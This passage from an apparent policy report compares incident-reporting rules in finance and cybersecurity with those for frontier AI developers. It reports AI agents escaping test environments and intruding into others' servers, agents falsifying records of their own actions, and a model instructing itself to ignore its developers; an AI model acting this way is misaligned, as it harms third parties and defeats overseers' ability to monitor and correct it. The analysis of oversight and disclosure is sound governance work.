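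Six governments disliked the portal for other reasons. The *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), by France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, argued in March that national response teams know the local industries and have spent years earning the trust of firms, which often need help as well as somewhere to report. Most firms operate in only one or a few member states, so they would gain little from a European portal. The governments also warned that a portal holding information about the weaknesses of organisations in 27 countries would attract attackers, and that its failure could interrupt reporting in all of them. They wanted an ENISA website that explains the rules and links to the national forms instead.

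They got most of what they wanted. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that this position replaces the European portal with one entry point in each country and adds an information point at EU level. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so the law could still change.

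Work on the forms has gone faster. National governments, the Commission and ENISA adopted common templates for NIS2 reports on 26 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting*. CADE's *EU cybersecurity group agrees common templates for NIS2 incident reporting* reports that the Commission plans to make the templates mandatory.

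Most of the six governments' arguments don't apply to frontier AI. There are only a few developers, they sell in every member state, and no national response team has a long relationship with them. A single European recipient therefore makes more sense for their reports than for a Spanish water company's. The warning that collecting reports in one place creates a tempting target still applies, as it would to any large collection of near-miss reports.

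### Duplicate reports in the United States

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies (cited in Wei and Heim). A listed bank in New York may have to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours, the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, and investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Utilities also face overlapping requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a Government Accountability Office panel where participants again complained that one incident could require several federal reports, each with its own definition and deadline.

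The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) was supposed to bring some order to this. It would require organisations in critical sectors to report to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA had missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

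Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The statute allows an organisation to skip the CISA report if it gives another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, and CISA has an agreement with that agency. This may not help banks much, because their 36-hour notice can be a single phone call with almost no details, which is easy to make but seems unlikely to replace a full report to CISA. Other authorities will seldom accept such a short notice in place of their own.

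### Whether the AI laws repeat the problem

Suppose that in March 2027, agents running on a large developer's model escape the developer's control and shut down the computers at a hospital in Lyon, and a patient dies as a result.

| Recipient | Who reports | First notice due |
|---|---|---|
| French authority under NIS2 | Hospital | 24 hours from awareness |
| New York's DIGIT | Developer | 72 hours from determination |
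| EU AI Office | Developer | 10 days from awareness of the model's involvement, or 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |

Illinois would add another recipient once its law starts in 2027. The hospital's report adds information because the hospital knows things the developer does not, but the developer's own reports mostly duplicate one another. The American reports take little extra work, since the states share a definition and New York's form requires the same four items as California's. A developer could send both states the same page. The European report needs a separate legal analysis and a longer form.

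Duplicate reporting is starting to recur with frontier AI, but on a much smaller scale than in banking. Only a few companies have these duties, and all of them can afford lawyers. The authorities' problem in 2026 was receiving hardly any reports, and it would be a mistake to eliminate duplicates by removing recipients before anyone knows which of them is competent.

Sharing reports between authorities would be safer. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states pass confidential AI reports to each other over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. In Europe, *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for a single entry point that also covers the AI Act, with one template for all the laws. A shared template would suit a cloud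 provider whose own model broke into its network, but fields such as downtime would be of little use for most AI incidents.

SB 53 instead lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow to meet the state's reporting duty. The document must be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard satisfies California's duty by complying with it, and violates California's law if it doesn't. New York's office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative, according to Davis Polk. If both states chose the same standard, one report could satisfy both.

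However, the federal standard does not have to require that any reports go to California. The state could be enforcing a reporting duty without seeing the reports, unless the federal agency agrees to share them. The provision also does not help with reports to the AI Office, because it covers only federal standards. CIRCIA is the closest existing candidate, but its purpose is to protect critical infrastructure from cyber incidents, so it would probably not meet California's requirement about catastrophic risk even once its rule is final.

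## What authorities do with the reports

An authority that receives an incident report might prevent further harm by advising the firm that reported, warning others at risk, publishing what it has learned, or changing its rules or supervision. The financial laws specify in detail what firms must report, but they require authorities to send back much less.

### Advice and warnings

Article 22 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 22 Supervisory feedback* (2022), requires a supervisor to acknowledge the first notice and each later report. The supervisor "may, where feasible" offer feedback or high-level guidance, such as anonymised information about similar threats, and may discuss the firm's repairs with it. A supervisor that sent only automatic receipts would comply. This is partly reasonable, because firms sent about 4,000 first notices in 2025, and a bank that has already replaced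 a broken server doesn't need advice.

NIS2, in the text published by Hannes Snellman, requires the national response team or authority to reply without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of the early warning. The reply must include initial feedback on the incident, and operational advice if the organisation asks for it. But an early warning contains so little information that the response team will usually have to call and ask questions before it can say anything useful.

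The US bank notification rule doesn't require regulators to reply. However, a bank's notice goes to a regulator that regularly examines the bank, and an examiner can use an incident to decide what to look at next. This may be more valuable than a quick email, but examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often examiners do this. Supervisors' practice in Europe is almost as hard to observe. The European Supervisory Authorities published figures on incidents, causes and costs for 2025, but none on how often supervisors gave firms advice.

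DORA relies on authorities to warn one another. National supervisors must pass the details of each major incident to the European Supervisory Authorities and the European Central Bank (ECB), which can alert supervisors elsewhere if the incident concerns them. There is no published count of these alerts. The European Union's NIS2 directive also lets an authority order an organisation to tell the people it serves about a significant cyber threat and how to protect themselves.

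Under NIS2, each country also sends the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, an anonymised summary of incidents, threats and near misses every three months, and ENISA reports its findings to national authorities every six months. These reports come far too late to warn anyone about an intruder, but they could reveal a trend that no single country would notice.

### The T2 outage of February 2025

The best documented case of learning from a financial incident is the failure of the euro area's large-value payment system, T2, on 27 February 2025. The failure began at 08:07 and by 10:15 had affected both T2 and its sister system for securities trades, T2S, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, staff first suspected the database, so they ran precautionary checks before switching to the backup site, and services resumed only after 18:00.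 The actual cause was a hardware component that failed at the same time as the mechanism meant to take over from it, which the vendor considered unprecedented. Some people received their salaries and pensions late.

Affected banks reported the outage to their supervisors under DORA, and the supervisors passed the reports on. The reports contributed to a peak in the February figures and to a three-paragraph account in the European Supervisory Authorities' yearly report of June 2026. The banks knew which of their payments were late but could not examine the storage system. The Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks) runs T2 itself and is not a financial entity under DORA.

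The technical lessons came from the Eurosystem's own investigation, which the ECB's Executive Board ordered. The resulting post-mortem, published in November 2025, listed 20 actions on technical monitoring, business continuity, decision-making and communication. The Eurosystem had completed most of them by the end of the year. The vendor issued updates to fix the weakness, and the auditors who check T2S every year are due to assess whether the measures are adequate. The European Supervisory Authorities refer readers to the ECB for details of the outage.

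Supervisors also quickly changed how they applied one rule. Firms normally pay a penalty when a securities trade fails to settle on time. About two weeks after the outage, the EU's markets authority announced that national supervisors did not expect penalties for trades that failed on 27 and 28 February, as A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025) reports. This was fair to the firms, but it did not address the cause of the outage.

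It is harder to tell whether the lessons prevented anything. The Eurosystem had already carried out a larger exercise of this kind after five incidents in 2020. BTW Media reports that an independent review found 40 problems, 17 of them high-priority. The review criticised, among other things, how the Eurosystem managed changes to its systems and tested the switch to backups. The Eurosystem drew up 155 actions in response and had completed all but one by July 2025.

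An ECB official said this overhaul had recently finished when the 2025 outage began, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, said the hardware failure was excusable but the lack of an instant backup was not. The official replied that the hardware had several backups and the ECB was trying to find out why they had not started.

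T2 stopped again on 29 June and 6 July 2026. The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026) attributes both outages to the same software update and puts the second at about 40 minutes. These outages were much shorter than earlier ones and had a new cause, which may be a sign of progress. But a single update caused both, which may mean that T2 still manages changes poorly, a problem the review of 2020 had already criticised. T2 has had too few outages to tell which interpretation is right.

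### What European supervisors plan to do with the data

The European Supervisory Authorities' yearly report must by law cover the number of major incidents, their nature, impact and costs, and the remedies firms applied. According to the first report's very general section on remedies, firms restored service with quick technical fixes, then improved their monitoring, testing and procedures for making changes. A bank engineer would learn little from this, but an anonymised summary of 3,383 incidents probably could not be much more specific.

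The data may become more useful to supervisors. The European Supervisory Authorities planned to introduce an IT tool during 2026 that automatically checks the reports national authorities send them and returns errors for correction. They also planned to help those authorities identify overdue cases and follow them up with firms. An incident without a final report usually has no confirmed root cause, so pursuing late reports should improve the statistics as well as compliance.

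The most promising plan is to link incident reports to firms' registers of ICT suppliers. DORA requires each firm to record all its contracts for ICT services and mark those that support critical or important functions. Suppose that 30 banks in four countries report login failures on the same morning, each describing the problem in its own words. If the registers show that all 30 use the same cloud provider, supervisors can start by investigating that provider. Supervisors already use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical enough for direct European oversight, so linking incidents to them could also change how suppliers are supervised. An AI authority has no such register of the businesses that build on each model. If it had one, it could check whether strange behaviour in a hospital's assistant and a bank's chatbot came from the same model.

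### Whether reporting reduces later incidents

There is little evidence that authorities' use of the reports reduces later incidents. No published study appears to have measured the effect of reporting under DORA, NIS2 or the US rule. The European Supervisory Authorities conclude that a harmonised reporting framework is a key element in strengthening the financial system's resilience, but they have only one year of data and nothing to compare it with. They also cite a survey in which the share of banks that had suffered a major incident from a successful attack fell from 35% to 28%. The fall is encouraging, but reporting may not have caused it, because attacks had also become less frequent and DORA introduced testing and other duties at the same time as reporting.

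The study of American data breach laws that Wei and Heim cite comes closest, but it concerns stolen personal data. It found that identity theft complaints fell, but companies may have taken more care because they feared publicity or a lawsuit. In that case, the fall did not depend on anything the attorneys general learned from the reports.

A reporting duty changes how many incidents people know about, which makes its effect on harm hard to measure. If reports rise after a law takes effect, systems may be getting worse or firms may be getting more diligent about reporting. NIS2 took effect on different dates in different countries, so researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing early and late countries on a measure that does not depend on the reports, such as outages recorded by outside monitoring services. Until someone does this, the case for reporting rests on its plausible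 uses, and lawmakers who copy the rules for AI will not know how much the rules reduce harm, if at all.

### How the AI Office handled the 2026 disclosures

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report to the AI Office but does not require the Office to reply. The first contacts in 2026 were informal. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public heard of them. OpenAI announced its link to the Hugging Face intrusion the day after discovering it, so on this account it told the Commission within about a day, which would be as fast as NIS2 requires.

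At that point, the AI Office could not compel anyone to tell it more. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* had pointed out that EU regulators could study a frontier model directly only if its developer volunteered access. OpenAI had offered access to one of its cybersecurity models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for its Mythos model, and that the Commission said it would obtain access if necessary once its powers began in August.

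The AI Office has used its new powers gradually:

- Its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports.
- By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests prompted by the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, in remarks relayed by Bot Mutiny.
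- In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.
- In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg story summarised by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

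Four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, which is the first thing it should learn from a reporting system. This is not especially slow for an investigation, since the Eurosystem took over eight months to publish its post-mortem of a one-day outage in a system it runs itself. But a warning has to be much faster, and there is no public sign that the AI Office warned other developers or the owners of affected websites in July. OpenAI's public announcement was perhaps the more effective warning, and it may have prompted Anthropic and Meta to disclose their own incidents.

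The AI Office has published no findings on the incidents either. It did present a review of recent AI developments, including incidents, to an advisory forum on 16 November. The review might influence future rules, but it does not help a developer who wants to know which test environments failed and why.

### Staff and powers

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began. They have to monitor the whole industry, so only some of their time will go to incidents. According to Mätzler, the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels let the office compare a developer's report with information from other sources.

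The AI Office can interview a developer's staff during an investigation, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales or cut off its access to the EU market. These powers are strong over a product on sale but poorly suited to an evaluation inside the developer's own network, because a model barred from the European market can still be tested in California. The threat of losing that market might persuade a developer to stop, but the office would first have to find out about the test, and the developer could argue that the research exemption applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly.

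It is also uncertain whether the office can check what it is told. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Incident reports raise the same problem. If a developer writes that it has found no other affected websites, an authority that cannot search the developer's logs cannot verify the claim.

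California's Office of Emergency Services has far less power. SB 53 lets it receive, review and pass on reports, but not inspect a developer or halt a test. The state attorney general can seek penalties afterwards. The office has some relevant expertise, since someone who co-wrote the Carnegie study that Ziosi worked on has moved there. According to that study, California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about AI incidents.

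Counsel Stack's copy of the statute also requires the emergency office to publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The report goes to the legislature and, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, to the governor.

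| | Bank supervisor under DORA | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the reporting firm | Receipt required, advice optional | Not required | Not required |
| Inspection | Regular supervision | Information requests, staff interviews, model evaluations | None |
| Power to stop an activity | Can order changes at the firm | Mainly through access to the EU market | None |
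| Published findings | Yearly statistics from the European authorities | None required | Yearly statistics from 2027 |

The fifth premise of the argument for copying finance was that the recipient can act on the report. This is partly true of the AI Office, which has most of the powers it needs for models on the market but has not yet shown it can use a report quickly. California's office can do little more than alert another authority and count the reports, so the premise hardly holds there.

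### Statistics about a handful of developers

Anonymised statistics suit banking because it has thousands of firms. Frontier AI has only a few, which makes it harder to protect confidentiality and to learn from the statistics.

There are so few frontier AI developers that a useful description of an incident will usually identify the company. Suppose California's first report mentions an incident in July 2026 in which agents escaped an evaluation and entered another company's servers. Readers would know which developer was involved. If the state removed the month, the type of system and the victim, readers would learn only that a model had escaped somewhere.

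The numbers will also be too small to show a trend. At DORA's rate of 0.18 major incidents per firm, five developers would report about one incident a year between them. Even if they averaged four a year in total, chance would produce a year with two or fewer about 24% of the time, assuming that incidents occur independently. A fall from four to two would therefore be weak evidence that safety had improved. Because the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet California's threshold, the first report may have no incidents to count.

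Statistics could still work for less serious events. If developers reported how many unsanctioned actions their agents took per thousand test runs, the counts would be large enough to compare from year to year. Developers would need a common definition of what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) finds that existing frameworks disagree on whether an event that could have caused harm counts as an incident, and that nobody has settled where one incident ends and the next begins. For example, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face within about two months, which one analyst might count as three incidents and another as one prolonged failure to isolate agents from the internet.

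Classification raises a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish schemes that sort incidents by harm from those that sort them by cause. The Hugging Face intrusion would be classed as a theft of credentials and code under the first kind, and as a failure to isolate a test, combined with tasks that gave agents a reason to cheat, under the second. They argue that several schemes can usefully coexist, but that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because companies' duties depend on them. An authority needs to know the cause of an incident to prevent a repetition, but the EU AI Act and most of California's list define incidents by harm.

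### Investigating single cases

Because frontier AI incidents are few and their causes unfamiliar, a detailed investigation of each serious case would be more informative than a yearly table. Finance relied on such an investigation after the T2 outage, when a post-mortem explained the peak in the statistics. Investigating every case would be feasible for four AI incidents, though impractical for 3,383 bank incidents. Losing anonymity would also matter less, since readers could probably identify the developer anyway.

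METR's investigation at OpenAI is the nearest example so far, but OpenAI decided what it could cover. A public investigator with legal powers could set its own scope, order the developer to preserve its logs and ask staff why they restarted the evaluations on 7 July. It would need people who understand both AI agents and computer security, and developers pay them very well. It could borrow specialists from evaluation groups for individual cases, if they had no ties to the developer.

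Evidence must be preserved until investigators can examine it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping two kinds of record. The technical record covers what users and agents did and how their permissions changed. The organisational record covers who approved a design, which safeguards the developer had documented and how staff passed on their concerns. They warn that the memory systems AI agents use today may not be good enough to trace an incident through many interacting agents. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, so investigators should ask customers and outsiders what they noticed as well as checking automatic alerts.

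Few governments are ready for this kind of work. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Learning from incidents was another particular weakness. Most countries were better at setting up institutions than at checking what developers told them. The assessment would miss any confidential arrangements, but developers elsewhere can't learn much from those.

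A published investigation, like a detailed near-miss report, could help someone repeat the escape on purpose. Investigators could handle this risk much as security researchers handle software flaws, by giving the details to other developers first and publishing them once those developers have fixed the weakness. The small number of developers helps here, because an authority could telephone all of them in an afternoon.

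## Whether firms report fully and truthfully

An authority can act only on incidents it knows about, and often it can learn of them only from the firm. The last premise of the argument for copying finance is that firms have reason to report truthfully. A firm that wants to keep an incident quiet can usually do so without lying, by classifying the incident as minor, or as a kind of event that the law doesn't cover, and sending nothing.

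### When silence is cheaper

Reporting has a cost even for a firm that did nothing wrong. The authority will ask questions, injured customers may sue, and the news may leak. Silence costs nothing unless someone else discovers the incident. A firm that thought only about money would report when

cost of reporting < p × (D + q × F)

where p is the chance that someone else discovers the incident, D is the damage that discovery would do to the firm, F is the fine for failing to report, and q is the chance that the authority could show that the law required a report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting costs €2 million, discovery would do €5 million of damage and the fine is €50 million.

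| Incident | p | q | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank outage | 95% | 90% | €47.5 million |
| Escape of an AI agent, clear duty to report | 10% | 90% | €5 million |
| Escape of an AI agent, doubtful duty | 10% | 10% | €1 million |
| The same escape, with records an inspector can read | 50% | 10% | €5 million |

The bank would report even without a fine. Its customers already know about the outage, so the damage from discovery alone would cost it €4.75 million on average. The AI developer would stay silent in the third case. A vague definition lowers the expected fine just as a low chance of discovery does, and the developer need not be acting in bad faith, because its lawyers may sincerely conclude there is nothing to report. If the fine were only €1 million, roughly California's maximum, silence would be cheaper for the developer even with a clear duty to report.

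In real companies, though, engineers may care more about safety than about the fine, and executives may want a regulator's goodwill. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI's link to the intrusion was likely to come out anyway.

### How the laws change the costs

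Confidentiality reduces the harm that firms risk by reporting. The American banking agencies apply their confidentiality rules to incident notices, and SB 53 exempts developers' reports from California's public records law.

NIS2 is also meant to reduce the legal risk of reporting. Article 23, in the text published by Hannes Snellman, provides that the "mere act of notification" must not expose an organisation to increased liability. This protection covers only the act of reporting. If a hospital reports a ransomware attack, the authority can still penalise it for the unpatched server that let the attackers in. For voluntary notices, Article 30 adds that reporting must not create obligations the organisation would otherwise have avoided, though Springlex's copy of the text shows an exception for criminal investigations.

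The Code of Practice for AI developers has a weaker version of the same idea. Hennis points out that its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". That recognition would not bind a court hearing a lawsuit over the incident.

CIRCIA, the American critical infrastructure law whose final rule is still pending, goes much further. Regulators generally may not use information obtained solely from a CIRCIA report to take action against the organisation that sent it, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. They can still consider the same facts if they come from another source.

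Fines make it more expensive for firms to hide incidents. NIS2 requires governments to set the maximum fine for essential organisations at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, and The Next Web notes that it also applies to developers that supply incomplete information. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine that large could deter a developer from hiding an incident even if discovery were unlikely, provided that the Commission could show that the developer had broken the rules.

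Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that the bill's critics had wanted. The protection is probably also too narrow for cases like the German wiki, which two insiders discussed with Reuters. The wiki posed no obvious catastrophic risk, and California did not require OpenAI to report it, so an employee who told the state about it might have had no protection under SB 53.

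### A log that supervisors can inspect

DORA has a better check on how firms classify incidents. Under Article 17, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a financial firm must record all its ICT-related incidents and significant cyber threats, including those it does not have to report. It must also identify and document their root causes. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets authority, presents this mainly as a way for firms to review and learn from their own incidents, but a supervisor can also ask to see these records.

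Suppose a bank's log for one year has nine outages lasting 110 to 120 minutes and none lasting 120 to 130. Because DORA's downtime limit is two hours, a supervisor would want to see the server records for those nine. Supervisors can also compare different banks' logs. If a shared supplier failed and eleven of its twelve bank customers classified the failure as major, the twelfth should be able to explain why it did not.

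A dishonest firm could leave an incident out of the log, but this is riskier than calling it minor. The duty to record an incident doesn't depend on its severity, so the firm couldn't later claim an honest misjudgement. Repair tickets, emails from suppliers and customer complaints would be evidence that the incident happened. The log therefore makes discovery more likely and a breach easier to prove. Outsiders can't tell how often supervisors read these logs, and the check does little if they never do.

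No AI law has a full equivalent. The nearest is Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, as act legal explains. Hennis adds that three other measures in the Code ask developers to consider near misses, for instance when deciding whether to reassess their safety framework, and compares this to an observational log. The comparison is generous, because a developer can consider near misses without keeping a complete list of them or recording why it judged each one not serious. The AI Office could request such records if they existed. SB 53 does not require such a log, and California's emergency office could not inspect one.

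For AI, a log would need to cover every unplanned loss of containment, monitoring or control. Monitoring software could write most of the entries, and staff would need to add a classification and a reason only for the more serious signals, such as an agent holding someone else's credentials. An inspector could sample the rest. With such a log, inspectors in the RubyGems case could have read what the agents did in May without relying on OpenAI's summary or the researchers' reconstruction.

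A developer would also have to store the log where AI agents cannot write to it, because METR's investigators found agents that had falsified records of their own actions. Engineers write less candidly when they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their notes. Lawmakers could reduce this worry by barring the use of the classification notes in private lawsuits, as CIRCIA does for reports, while leaving the technical records available.

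### Evidence of under-reporting

Nobody can directly count the incidents that firms fail to report. National authorities received few reports under the first NIS directive, of 2016, even though it protected firms from increased liability for notifying. Firms may have withheld reports, but many incidents may also not have qualified, because the directive required operators of essential services to report only incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of those services. NIS2's wider definition, which includes incidents capable of causing severe disruption, should help to distinguish between these explanations as more data arrive.

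The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that banks failed to label some payment-related incidents as such. This suggests carelessness more than concealment. The banks had reported those incidents and seem to have chosen the wrong category, which a supervisor can correct because it has the report.

Evidence that incidents go unreported is clearer in healthcare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports had left gaps and produced data that were hard to compare. In an emergency department study that Wei and Heim cite, staff reports were the most useful for finding new incidents, but reports from patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

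Uber's 2016 data breach is an extreme example of how a firm can conceal an incident by misclassifying it. Attackers took data on 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber treated the breach as a routine payment to researchers, giving the attackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for finding security flaws. The breach came to light only because new managers looked into it, and Uber disclosed it in November 2017. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

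### Public disclosure to investors

Bank supervisors receive incident reports in confidence, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents publicly. Under a rule adopted in July 2023, a company has four business days after judging an incident material to file a public notice, called a Form 8-K. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* dates the start of the requirement to December 2023. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its material impact, according to the online guide *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*. The Attorney General can delay publication on national security grounds.

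At first, companies used the new form even for incidents they had not found to be material. In January 2024 Microsoft filed one about a Russian group that had read senior executives' emails, but said the intrusion had not materially affected its operations. That May an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could distinguish them from material ones. These companies seem to have worried more about disclosing too late than about looking alarmist.

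False statements to investors are illegal, so companies also have to be careful about what they publish. In October 2024 four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC almost $7 million in total for playing down how a Russian espionage campaign, spread through SolarWinds software, had affected them. That case rested on older disclosure rules. A misleading sentence in a confidential report to a bank supervisor can also be an offence, but far fewer people could notice it.

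Publicity can help attackers too. In November 2023 a ransomware group known as AlphV or BlackCat said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which sells lending software to banks. When the company did not pay, the group complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had missed the four-day deadline. The complaint had no legal basis, because the rule had not yet taken effect and the four days would in any case have run from when MeridianLink judged the incident material. But the group had used the rule as a new way to put pressure on a victim.

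Five financial industry associations cited this case in May 2025 when they asked the SEC to drop the requirement. Their *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* covers both the Form 8-K rule and the matching rule for foreign companies. The associations argued that early publication exposes companies that are still under attack and conflicts with the confidential reports that banks already make. The 2026 guide still describes the four-day rule as current, and it is unclear how the SEC will answer the petition.

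The SEC's test is also weak for AI incidents because it measures importance to investors. An agent that switched off its monitoring for forty minutes would hardly affect a developer's share price. Public disclosure is more useful when outsiders need to protect themselves, as did the owners of the websites that OpenAI's agents used. An authority could publish a short warning without naming the developer or the technique.

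### The theft of bank regulators' emails

Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for firms only if the authority can keep the information secret. In February 2025 the OCC, one of the three agencies behind the US bank notification rule, discovered that intruders had been reading its staff's emails. Bloomberg reported that since 2023 the intruders had accessed about 150,000 messages from the accounts of roughly 100 officials. The OCC told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it used in its examinations.

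JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly stopped sharing some information with the OCC electronically afterwards. They still had to report, but they could choose how much to volunteer and by what route. The notification rule lets banks email their notices, so the notices may end up in accounts like these. A notice that records only that an incident happened would be of little use to a thief, which is an advantage of the very short notice used under the American rule.

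An AI authority's files would be more dangerous to lose, and the authority would have to protect them against AI agents that can break into well-run companies. It could limit the damage from a breach by collecting less. Developers could give the first notice by telephone, and inspectors could read the detailed log at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions.

### How OpenAI classified the wiki and RubyGems

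Customers notice a bank's outage, but often only the developer can see what its models did. Outside researchers found the German wiki partly by luck, because the site kept its edit history. SiliconANGLE reports that they used this history to rebuild deleted pages. If the agents had exchanged notes on a private server, there might have been no such history.

OpenAI had some good reasons for not treating the wiki as a reportable incident. It had followed what it called a "traditional security incident response playbook" for the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had broken into someone else's servers. It classed the wiki as misalignment, and it was right that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) also places the wiki below the AI Act's threshold. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident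 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) says the case does not fit the categories for which the Code sets deadlines.

These reasons explain why OpenAI might have sent no formal report in the spring or summer. They don't explain as well why it told nobody, not even the site's host, for weeks after its officials learned of the activity. In September, OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices for misalignment needed to expand.

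Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. But Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) both quote Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, discussing the report on 7 September. Regnier's confirmation is the better evidence. How much the report shows about OpenAI's candour depends on when it was sent, which is unknown. If OpenAI sent it before the story broke on 4 September, it volunteered an incident that it could probably have kept quiet. Reporting afterwards would have risked little, because the incident was already public.

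RubyGems is a harder case. OpenAI was correct not to report it if its own account is accurate, but the company said only that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation, which is weaker than denying it. OpenAI was judging its own case with records nobody else could read, so the AI Office could not tell from the absence of a report whether it had judged correctly.

In other cases, developers disclosed incidents late. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's intrusions into three companies, and did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. These cases can't be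 used to estimate how often developers stay silent, because they exclude incidents that nobody discovered and any that developers reported in confidence.

OpenAI's behaviour since September is some evidence on the other side. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company disclosed six more incidents on 16 September. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself in its working summaries to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Outsiders would almost certainly not have discovered this. A company that considered only the fines and the chance of discovery would not have disclosed it, although by then OpenAI also had a reputation to repair.

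The disclosure framework that it announced the same day lets any employee flag a suspected case. Staff then sort cases into three tracks:

- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI will publish within six business days
- cases that need a minor investigation, within twelve business days
- larger investigations, which take longer and generally include complex cases involving third parties

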